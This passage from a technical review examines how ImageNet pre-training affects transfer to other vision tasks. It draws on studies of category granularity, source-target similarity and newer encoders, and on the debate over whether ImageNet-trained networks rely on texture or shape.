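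ImageNet-1k has more training images of cars (12,455) than Stanford Cars does (8,144), so a shortage of relevant photographs does not explain the result for cars. But ImageNet-1k sorts its cars into only 10 broad categories, such as "sports car", and a network can tell these apart without learning what distinguishes one model year from the next. By contrast, most of the breeds in the dataset of cat and dog breeds are ImageNet categories. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that pre-training helps less the further a task diverges from ImageNet's labels. This is consistent with the choice of categories shaping the features, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and Kornblith and colleagues did not vary the categories.

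Pre-training still saved much training time. Inception v4 took an average of 1,151 steps to reach 90% of its best odds of correct classification when fine-tuned, and 19,531 steps, or 17 times as many, when trained from scratch. Pre-training also helped on every dataset when labelled images were scarce, but on the aircraft dataset, training from scratch caught up at 1,600 images, or 16 per category. The researchers chose the settings for these small-data runs using a large validation set, so an engineer who had only that few images might get worse results.

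In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) challenged the importance of ImageNet pre-training for object detection, one of its great successes since R-CNN. They trained standard detectors from random weights on COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes. They kept the settings earlier researchers had tuned for pre-trained networks and changed only the length of training. The detectors ended up no worse than pre-trained ones, even with a tenth of the training data. A larger system trained without any outside data reached an average precision of 50.9, about level with the top entries in the 2017 COCO competition, which had used ImageNet. Pre-training sped up early training but did not necessarily improve the final result.

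Medical images look very different from ImageNet's photographs. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that pre-training added little on two large medical imaging tasks, and that small, simple networks performed about as well as the standard ImageNet architectures. They attributed some of the differences that pre-training did make to the excessive size of the standard networks rather than to sophisticated reuse of features. Another part of the benefit came from the scale of the pre-trained weights, which is unrelated to what the features detect. This matters for studying bias because a network may benefit from ImageNet pre-training without relying on much of what it learned from the photographs.

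By contrast, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2021) reported in *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* that networks pre-trained on ImageNet beat randomly initialized ones in every comparison. For semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, pre-training improved scores by 5% to 46% even when the networks were trained on all the target data. Their target datasets were mostly far smaller than COCO, which probably explains much of the disagreement with the detection results. They also set the number of training steps for each dataset in advance, whereas He, Girshick and Dollár trained the randomly initialized networks for longer.

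### How closely the source images match the target

Kornblith's comparison used one source dataset, whereas Mensink and colleagues varied the source in over 2,000 experiments with 20 datasets. The datasets covered photographs of everyday life, street scenes taken from cars, aerial and underwater pictures, indoor scenes, close-ups and computer-generated images. The tasks were segmentation, object detection, depth estimation and locating body parts.

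Every network started with ImageNet-1k. The researchers trained it on a second source dataset, then fine-tuned it on the target, and compared the result with the usual direct route from ImageNet to the target. If m is the score on the target task, the gain from the extra source S for a target T is

gain = (m(T after S) / m(T directly from ImageNet) − 1) × 100

With few target images (150 for most datasets), 85% of target tasks had at least one source that improved results by more than 2% over standard ImageNet weights, and 67% had one that improved them by more than 10%. With the full target data, these shares fell to 56% and 19%. Standard ImageNet weights are therefore usually not the best available starting point, although the better encoders in this study all began with them.

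The kind of image mattered more than the number of images. To measure how well a source covers a target, the researchers took each target image, found the most similar source image according to a network's features, and averaged these distances:

D(T|S) = (1/|T|) Σ_t min_s d(f_t, f_s)

Here f_t and f_s are the feature vectors of a target and a source image, and d is the distance between them. The rank correlation between this measure and the gain had a magnitude of 0.40, compared with 0.12 for the size of the source dataset.

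The measure works only when distances are taken from target images to source images. In further experiments that limited every source to 1,500 images, the correlation was 0.42 when the researchers measured how far each target image was from its nearest source image, but only 0.06 when they measured how far each source image was from its nearest target image. A good source needs to contain images like those in the target, and including many unlike them does little harm. With the number of images held equal, Mapillary, a collection of street scenes from several continents, was still a better source for most other driving datasets than collections from only India, only the United States or mainly Germany. If the same holds for ImageNet, its surplus of dog images would matter less than the kinds of images it lacks. But these experiments compared whole datasets, so they are only indirect evidence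 about categories within one.

How well ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer also depends on the target datasets. Most of Kornblith's 12 datasets are academic benchmarks built, like ImageNet, from pictures found on the web. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of these, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better.

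### Comparisons with newer encoders

Many newer encoders learn from far more images than ImageNet holds, often without category labels. DINOv3, also used in the tests on household objects, was trained on about 1.7 billion images. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) asked whether DINOv3 should replace ImageNet weights in factories. They compared two sets of weights for a small version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. One set came from ordinary training on ImageNet-1k, and the other from distillation, in which the small network learned to reproduce the features of the larger DINOv3.

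The tasks were to mark defects on steel sheets and rubber rings, outline aircraft in aerial photographs, and find flaws in X-rays of metal castings. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between columns.

| Encoder and pre-training | Encoder weights | Steel | Rubber rings | Aerial | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | fine-tuned | 63.3 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 24.4 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | frozen | 62.0 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 21.3 |
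| ConvNeXt, DINOv3 | frozen | 62.4 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | fine-tuned | 63.0 | 73.3 | 82.9 | 29.7 |
| ConvNeXt, DINOv3 | fine-tuned | 64.0 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 27.8 |

With frozen weights, DINOv3 had no clear advantage on the colour photographs and did very badly on X-rays. After fine-tuning, it was the best option for all three kinds of photograph, but ImageNet weights were still better on X-rays. The gains on steel and rubber were only 0.7 to 2.3 points according to the paper's results table, although its text gives them as more than 10. Each score comes from a single training run, and the rubber rings had only 39 validation images, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The much larger gap on X-rays with frozen weights is less likely to be.

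ImageNet accuracy has predicted performance much less well when the encoder is part of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) connected 15 frozen encoders, all trained on ImageNet-1k, to the same language model through a small network called a connector. They trained the connector and the language model the same way each time. The tests included six sets of questions about pictures and four sets that required locating the object a phrase described.

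The 15 encoders came from four families. ViT, the vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. MaxViT adds convolutions. VMamba passes information along the rows and columns of the patch grid, and MambaVision combines a similar mechanism with a transformer. The table shows five of the encoders.

| Encoder | ImageNet-1k accuracy | Image classification with frozen features | Locating objects | All language-model tests |
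|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.8 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 52.0 |
| MaxViT-T | 83.4 | 69.2 | 15.8 | 53.0 |
| MaxViT-L | 84.9 | 75.9 | 10.8 | 51.1 |
| MambaVision-L2 | 85.3 | 48.3 | 31.2 | 53.4 |
| VMamba-S | 83.6 | 79.5 | 39.2 | 59.3 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the overall score was only 0.11. Within the MaxViT family, each larger and more accurate version scored lower than the one before. The larger MaxViTs were still better than the smallest at ordinary classification of new datasets, so their features remained useful for some tasks. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that strong classifiers keep information that identifies the main object and discard information about where things are. Training on ImageNet's task does little to encourage a network to keep location information.

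Low scores at locating objects may be partly due to the system around the encoder. One large encoder with additional training in object detection scored 13.1 at locating objects. Adding a layer to the connector raised the score to 44.6, so the features already contained location information that the rest of the system had not used. The main comparison used the simpler connector, so its low scores do not prove that an encoder's features lack this information.

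Some of the old relationship still holds for plain image classification. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) adapted 11 ImageNet-1k models, including ConvNeXt, transformers and Mamba models, to eight tasks. It used visual prompting, which keeps the model frozen, including its 1,000-way output layer. Training adjusts a pattern of pixels added to every input image, and a new layer converts the 1,000 ImageNet scores into predictions for the new task.

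ImageNet accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on six of the eight tasks, most strongly for food (0.73) and textures (0.66). The correlation was −0.23 for German traffic signs and for types of land in satellite images, both of which look unlike ImageNet's photographs. The correlation with average accuracy over all eight tasks was 0.60. With only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so only the food and texture correlations are clearly significant, and the negative ones could be due to chance.

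Hergenröther and Orvieto used released weights trained with different recipes, and their models' ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 81.1% to 84.5%. Either could lower the correlation, so the drop from Kornblith's 0.99 does not show that the relationship has weakened over time. The ranking of models also depends on the adaptation method. On textures, the ViT came last of six models with visual prompting, at 62.1%, but second to a Swin transformer with both a linear classifier on frozen features (71.4%) and full fine-tuning (75.3%).

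### When an ImageNet encoder is still a sensible choice

In a recent study of dental X-rays, ImageNet weights did better than a seemingly more relevant alternative. Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, sorted 5,300 X-rays of single teeth into healthy, decayed, crowned and root-canal-treated. They put each patient's X-rays entirely in either the training data or the test data, because a network trained on some of a patient's teeth may score too well when tested on the others.

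In Rahman and Bagci's tests, a DenseNet121 pretrained on ImageNet achieved an average F1 score of 0.979, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms in any category. The same architecture pretrained on chest X-rays scored 0.937. Three other ImageNet encoders, including a ResNet-50, scored between 0.971 and 0.976, so the choice of ImageNet encoder made little difference. Rahman and Bagci fine-tuned only the output layer and the last block, which left most of the chest X-ray features unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. They did not test DINOv3 or training from scratch, so the results show an advantage for ImageNet pretraining only over chest X-ray pretraining.

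An ImageNet encoder is still a reasonable choice when there are few labelled images, the task is to classify whole pictures, and either the pictures resemble ImageNet's or no well-matched source dataset exists. Kornblith and colleagues found that with between 47 and 800 training images in total, a linear classifier on frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better. For one large VMamba model, Hergenröther and Orvieto also needed less graphics memory to train a linear classifier (11.2 gigabytes) than to fine-tune the full model (72.3 gigabytes).

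The case for ImageNet features is weaker when a frozen encoder must locate objects, or when a project has a large labelled dataset and time to train on it. Encoders trained on captions are clearly better for answering questions about pictures. In tests by Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, a CLIP encoder about the same size as the largest VMamba scored 66.2 overall, compared with 59.3 for the best ImageNet-1k encoder. In most other situations, the evidence favours trying two or three encoders on a small part of the target data, which Mensink and colleagues found to be a good way to rule out unhelpful sources.

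### What comparisons of finished models cannot separate

An encoder depends on its architecture, its training recipe, the amount of training data and the choice of categories. Kornblith's main experiment varied only the architecture. All 16 networks learned the same 1,000 categories, including dog breeds, so even a correlation of 0.99 does not show whether a different list of categories would have produced better features. The comparison of public weights varied both architecture and recipe, and the effect of one masked the effect of the other until the researchers retrained all the networks with the same recipe.

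The encoders in the industrial comparison shared the ConvNeXt architecture but differed in nearly everything else. DINOv3 used over a thousand times as many images, no category labels and a large teacher network, and any of these could explain its gains on photographs or its failure on X-rays. The two dental encoders also shared an architecture, but chest X-rays differ from ImageNet in subject, colour, labels and number of images.

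Supplementary results from Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla come closer to testing the effect of the categories, because they compare the same architectures trained on either ImageNet-1k or full ImageNet. With full ImageNet, ViT-B's overall score rose from 51.4 to 61.0, but MambaVision-B's fell from 53.1 to 42.5. Full ImageNet has about 20 times as many categories, but it also has 11 times as many images, and the encoders' developers used different training recipes. To isolate the effect of the categories, researchers would have to train one architecture with one recipe on equal numbers of images and change only the list of categories.

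## Experiments that vary the pre-training categories

Huh and colleagues came close to this kind of controlled test in 2016. They repeatedly trained AlexNet from random weights, changing the labels or the number of images each time. They fine-tuned each trained network on three tasks: finding objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, recognising people's actions in PASCAL photographs, and sorting pictures from the SUN dataset into 397 types of scene.

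The experiments measured object detection by mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. For one category, such as "dog", the boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of all the dogs found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. If a test set has two dogs and the detector's first and third boxes are right, precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all categories (20 in PASCAL), usually multiplied by 100.

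### Fewer images and coarser labels

| Pre-training of AlexNet | PASCAL detection (mAP) | SUN scenes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-1k | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 500 images per category | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 250 images per category | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| All images, 127 coarse categories | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 | 30.0 |

Halving the number of images lowered mAP by only 1.3 points. For the coarse labels, Huh and colleagues kept all the images but replaced each category with a broader one from higher up the WordNet tree. The 127 new categories include "bird", "snake", "furniture" and "mammal". Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, counted 218 mammals among the 1,000 original categories, including all the dogs. A network trained on the coarse labels was therefore never trained to distinguish a husky from a poodle,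 or even a dog from an elephant. It still kept about 84% of the improvement that pre-training gives over random weights, on both detection and scene classification.

This is the best direct evidence against the belief that ImageNet features are good because of the dog breeds. But the experiment kept all the dog photographs, so it tested the effect of the breed labels and not the effect of replacing the dogs with other things. Neither target task requires identifying breeds. PASCAL does include five kinds of mammal (cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep), but Huh and colleagues report only the average over all 20 categories, so the loss on those five could be larger than the average.

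With milder merging, networks trained on 918 or 753 categories did better than the original on actions and scenes. With 486 categories, the score fell by 1.7 points on detection and 0.8 on scenes, and rose by 0.6 on actions. These differences are small, and the scene results come from single runs, but there is no evidence here that 1,000 categories is an especially good choice.

The coarse network also learned distinctions that its labels did not require. Huh and colleagues gave each picture from the original fine categories the label of the picture with the most similar features. This was only about 15% less accurate with features from the 127-category network than with features trained on the fine labels. Two schnauzers look alike, so a network may give them similar features even if it was trained only to label them as mammals.

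### Target tasks that need fine distinctions

Fine-grained labels matter more when the target task is also fine-grained. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) pre-trained versions of a vision transformer on full ImageNet, replacing the labels with progressively broader ones from the WordNet tree, and then adapted each version to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k.

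| Categories in pre-training | Accuracy with frozen encoder | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| 5,995 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| 2,281 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| 519 | 69.0 | 77.5 |
| 160 | 63.7 | 75.5 |
| 38 | 57.4 | 72.8 |

Going from the finest labels to the coarsest lowered accuracy by 24 points with a frozen encoder and by about 10 with fine-tuning. The test favours fine labels, however, because the target task, ImageNet-1k, is part of full ImageNet, so the finest labels already include its categories, such as dog breeds. When the task was only to decide whether a picture showed a living thing, the error rate was 6.6% after pre-training on all 21,843 categories and 7.9% after pre-training on the same two-way task. That gain is modest, and each figure comes from one pre-training run.

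Hong and colleagues also offer an explanation, which they prove for a small network and idealised data. Suppose a network has to separate dogs from cats. Ear shape distinguishes them in most pictures, while a poodle's curly coat appears only in pictures of poodles. If there are k breeds, each breed's own cue appears about k times less often than the shared one, and the weights that detect it grow about k times more slowly. When the only label is "dog", ear shape is enough to bring the training loss close to zero, so the network barely learns breed-specific cues such as the curly coat and fails on a close-up that leaves out the ears. With breed labels, the coat is as common within its category as the ears are, and the network learns both.

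Finer pre-training labels improve accuracy only up to a point. Hong and colleagues used ResNet-34 networks to sort pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, into 11 broad groups. The error rate fell from 5.25% with no finer labels to 4.79% after pre-training on 1,103 categories, and was 4.84% with 6,485. Randomly assigned fine labels raised it to over 6%. Splitting the ImageNet-1k categories further, into 2,000 to 8,000 clusters of similar pictures, did not improve accuracy on the original 1,000.

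### More categories or more images of each

To test whether a dataset with a fixed number of images should have more categories or more images per category, Huh and colleagues compared 1,000 categories with smaller random selections of them. With 500,000 images, the PASCAL detection score was 57.0 with 1,000 categories and 57.1 with 500. With 250,000 images, it was 52.5 with 1,000 categories and 54.8 with 250. The second comparison seems to favour fewer categories, but Huh and colleagues elsewhere report 54.6 for what appears to be the same 1,000-category network, which would remove nearly all of the difference. On scenes, neither choice was consistently better.

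*On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison over a much wider range, mainly with frozen ResNet-18 features and six target tasks. Intermediate numbers of categories worked best. With 50,000 pre-training images in total, a dog-breed classifier misclassified 65.0% of its test images after pre-training on 1,000 categories and 59.1% after pre-training on 200. For indoor scenes, the error rates were 57.5% and 54.1%.

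Their theory puts an upper limit on the error in the target task:

limit = A/√n + B/√K + C/√N + D

Here K is the number of categories, n the number of images in each, and N = nK the total. A, B, C and D depend on the source and the task. For a fixed N, the limit is lowest when

K = (B/A)√N

so four times as many images call for twice as many categories. From small trial runs, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 100,000 images should have between 190 and 418 categories, depending on the target task. Applied to the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k, the same rule gives roughly 680 to 1,500. The contest's 1,000 categories may therefore be a reasonable number for a dataset of that size, though this stretches the rule far past the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. They drew their categories at random, so their results concern how many categories a dataset has and not which ones.

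### Removing the target's own categories

Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet category that corresponds to one of PASCAL's 20 and pre-trained AlexNet on the remaining 771. The detection score on PASCAL fell from 58.3 to 57.8, hardly more than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. A network can therefore learn useful features for detecting cats or buses without any cat or bus categories in its pre-training data. Pre-training on Places, a large dataset of scenes, gave 53.8, so object photographs were still a better source for this task than photographs of places.

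### Natural and man-made things, layer by layer

Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet-1k into 551 man-made and 449 natural categories and trained an eight-layer network, a close copy of AlexNet, on each half. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied and froze the first n layers of one network, then trained the remaining layers from random weights on the half that network had not seen. When n = 7, only the output layer is trained, as in ordinary fixed-feature transfer.

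For comparison, they also split the 1,000 categories at random, which puts similar categories in both halves. ImageNet-1k has 13 members of the cat family, for example, so each half gets six or seven on average. With seven frozen layers, a network transferred from one half to the other was 8 percentage points less accurate than a network trained on the second half from the start. The gap was 25 points when the split separated natural from man-made things.

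In the random split, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, since they detect edges, patches of colour and other simple patterns found in any photograph. The third layer lost a little accuracy and the later ones lost more. Some of the loss in the middle of the network occurred even without a change of categories. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same half, accuracy also dropped, most of all at layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another during the original training, and retraining the upper layers did not fully restore that fit. This effect had almost gone by layers 6 and 7, so the losses there came mainly from features specific to the original categories.

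Even features from the unrelated half were far better than random ones. With three or more layers of frozen random filters, the network did little better than guessing.

Yosinski and colleagues also fine-tuned the copied layers, but only for the random halves. These networks scored 1.6 points higher on average than those trained on the target half alone. The gain remained after 450,000 further training steps. Extra training on the same half gave no such gain, so the benefit must have come from the other half's categories. The researchers did not test whether features learned from furniture and vehicles would help as much with animals after fine-tuning.

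Huh and colleagues used a similar division to test whether unrelated categories do harm. One half consisted mostly of objects and the other mostly of living things. A network trained only on the objects classified them with 53.2% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for one pre-trained on both halves and then fully fine-tuned on the objects. For living things, the figures were 64.3% and 64.1%. When the categories were split at random, so that each half had categories related to those in the other, the additional categories raised accuracy by 0.7 and 2.2 points. The small harm from unrelated categories is consistent with Mensink's finding that dissimilar images in a source do little damage, and it may be specific to AlexNet.

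### Animals, other things and random selections

Iyer and colleagues tested the question on a task that ImageNet should suit badly, because specialists had found errors in its wildlife data. They fine-tuned all the weights of pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on iNaturalist photographs of 5,388 animal species, with 50 images per species. They compared each pre-trained network with one trained on the same photographs from random weights, and called the difference in accuracy the pre-training gain.

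Their finding that a bird's gain had little to do with how well ImageNet represented its species came from comparing species that had at least 40 correct images in ImageNet's validation set, according to the specialists' corrected labels, with species that had none. But every bird in the comparison came from a family with at least one member in ImageNet, so even the species with no images had relatives there. A network that has seen blue jays may have learned something useful about other jays.

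Iyer and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about the same amount for all the main groups of animals. Mammals gained no more than the others, even though ImageNet-1k has so many dog breeds.

They then pre-trained ResNet-50s on parts of ImageNet-1k: its 398 animal categories, the 602 others, random selections from the whole list, and smaller samples of each. After fine-tuning on iNaturalist, they found the following:

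- All 1,000 categories gave the highest accuracy by far.
- For a given number of categories, animals were the best choice. The 398 animal categories did about as well as the 602 others and clearly better than 398 random ones.
- Random selections did about as well as the same number of non-animal categories, even though some 40% of a random selection is animals.

A longer list of categories also brings more images, so the first result does not show that variety is valuable in itself. Iyer and colleagues infer from the surprising third result that a network trained on a mixture learns general features, such as simple shapes and textures, and that ImageNet's animals are "almost irrelevant" to its usefulness for iNaturalist. They think a network learns features specialised for animals only when it is trained on animals alone.

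Their second experiment complicates this. It adapted the same networks to ImageNet's 398 animal categories instead of iNaturalist's species. This time, random selections of pre-training categories did far better than non-animal ones, and about as well as the animals in them would have done alone, so the animals accounted for nearly all the benefit.

The two experiments used different training procedures as well as different target datasets. Iyer and colleagues trained all the weights on iNaturalist for 60 passes through the images, but trained only the last layer on ImageNet's animals, for 15 passes. Pre-training on 100 random ImageNet categories also already includes the photographs and labels of about 40 of the 398 animals, which gives the network an advantage that would not carry over to a new task.

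Another possible explanation for the iNaturalist result is that fine-tuning on about 269,000 animal photographs built the animal features that some networks lacked, which would make their starting points look more alike than they were. Iyer and colleagues mention that freezing the weights severely hurt accuracy on iNaturalist, so the pre-trained features were evidently not good enough without fine-tuning. Testing the networks from each selection of categories on iNaturalist with frozen weights would help separate the two explanations, and so would full fine-tuning on animals that no network had seen.

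Either way, with this much target data and full fine-tuning, the mix of categories in ImageNet made little difference to which animals benefited. This finding comes from one architecture and one family of tasks. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) points in the same direction. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did better than those pre-trained on Snapshot Serengeti, a set of wildlife-camera pictures much closer to the test images. Pre-training on both shortened fine-tuning but gave no higher accuracy than ImageNet alone. The study compared whole datasets, so the categories are only one of several possible reasons for these results.

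### When a classifier's features should transfer

A mathematical analysis gives a reason why frozen features depend on the training categories. Yoo, Lee and colleagues, in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, studied a network with two layers after a single training step, when the calculations are still manageable. At that point its features are roughly the sum of a random part, left over from the starting weights, and a learned part. For two training categories, the learned part depends on a direction

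β = (1/N) (Σ x over the first category − Σ x over the second)

where each x is an image written as a list of numbers and N is the number of training images. With equally many images in both categories, β points from the average image of one towards the average image of the other. A new image affects the learned part only through the product β · x, which measures how far the image lies along that direction.

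Suppose, to simplify, that two numbers describe each picture, the animal's coat length and the number of wheels. The training categories are a long-haired and a short-haired dog, so β = (1, 0). The learned part can distinguish a new breed with coat length 0.2 from one with coat length 0.9, because β · x is 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. For a bicycle (0, 2) and a car (0, 4), β · x is zero, so only the random part can separate them.

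Yoo and colleagues conclude that images of a category the network has never seen cluster more tightly if they resemble the training categories, meaning that β · x is far from zero. They also conclude that two such categories move apart if they resemble different training categories but end up close together if they resemble the same one, and that greater similarity to it brings them closer.

With more than two training categories, each pair of categories gives its own direction. The differences between the averages of the 118 dog categories can span up to 117 independent directions, while those between the three categories of people span at most two. Comparisons with other categories add more directions, but on this account a frozen ImageNet encoder should be much better at separating unfamiliar dogs than unfamiliar people.

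The researchers also trained ResNets on cars, birds, shop products and clothes, and tested how well the frozen features grouped images from new categories of each. Training on the same kind of object as the test images gave the better result in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding related ImageNet categories to the training data helped with cars and birds when the network started from random weights. Adding all of ImageNet's categories had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones.

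The theory fits the 25-point loss that Yosinski and colleagues measured when transferring features between natural and man-made things. But it describes only one step of training, while real encoders train for hundreds of thousands. Because it also assumes that features stay fixed afterwards, it makes no prediction for fine-tuning, where the mammals in Iyer's experiment gained no more than other animals.

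## Tests of the visual cues that the features rely on

A network might recognise a cat by its outline, its fur or the sofa underneath it. Comparing encoders trained on different categories does not reveal which cues they use, so researchers edit pictures and record how a network's answers change. Most of these studies test complete ImageNet classifiers, including the output layer, so their results apply only indirectly to a reused encoder.

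### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture suggest different categories. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. For this picture, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three predictions was a kind of cat.

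The full cue-conflict test has 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. The researchers made them from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which the tested networks had classified correctly. Volunteers saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The result is a single number:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

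Here n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn shapes. Results from BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, support this. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet included the right category in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On this stylised version, the same kind of BagNet scored 10% and an ordinary ResNet-50 79%. Training on the stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

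The architecture can therefore learn shapes, and whether it does depends on the training data. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, which has different pictures and categories, had a similar texture bias, so the problem isn't limited to ImageNet.

### Cropping, blurring and the dog breeds

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of ImageNet training that causes texture bias. One possible cause was random cropping, the standard practice of cutting out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarging it. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Training on the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

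Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise also increased shape bias, and the effects were cumulative. When all three were combined with larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Many of ImageNet's dog breeds have much the same shape, so a network that must tell them apart may learn to rely on their coats. Hermann and colleagues also tested whether training without labels would reduce this texture bias. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But a network trained with labels and SimCLR's crops, colour changes and blur reached 40.4%. The alterations to the pictures therefore seem to explain the difference, and the breed labels seem to contribute little.

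This doesn't fully rule out the dog categories as a cause, because the researchers trained every network on the same dog photographs and every final classifier on ImageNet's labels. A better test would remove the dog categories and measure shape bias again.

The experiment most relevant to transfer used frozen networks. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last block to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures. It correctly identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The encoder had therefore kept a good deal of shape information that its own output layer hardly used but a new output layer could use. However, average pooling removed some of that information, and engineers usually reuse the pooled features.

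### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias formula itself. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, while another manages 80% and 20%. Then

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

and the two have the same shape bias, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. The ratio also rises when a network merely gets worse at textures.

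Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for the ordinary network. Nearly all of this apparent gain came from a loss of texture recognition. The rotation network named the shape in 14.2% of the pictures, barely more than the ordinary network's 13.5%, but it named the texture in only 29.8%, compared with 48.2% for the ordinary network. Their result for blur, noise and colour is sounder, because the share of shape answers more than tripled, from 11.7% to 38.3%.

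The cue-conflict pictures also have problems. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Convolutional networks did poorly on both, naming the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21% when they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

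Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add three complaints:

- The texture samples also carry colours and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does.
- The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

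Geirhos and colleagues had partly checked the human side of the comparison. They told ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, and these people still often chose the shape. But they clicked on the same icons, so the third complaint still applies.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly supports the second complaint. When the researchers removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, shape-bias scores rose consistently across 86 models. This edit raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as stylised training had raised other networks' scores on the original images. Part of the measured texture bias therefore comes from how Geirhos and colleagues built the test.

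### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as ears and wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 ImageNet pictures, and this time people chose from written category names.

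The table gives the accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
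| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. They also found that a modern training recipe reduced this dependence, with the same architecture keeping 62% of its accuracy when local shapes were broken up.

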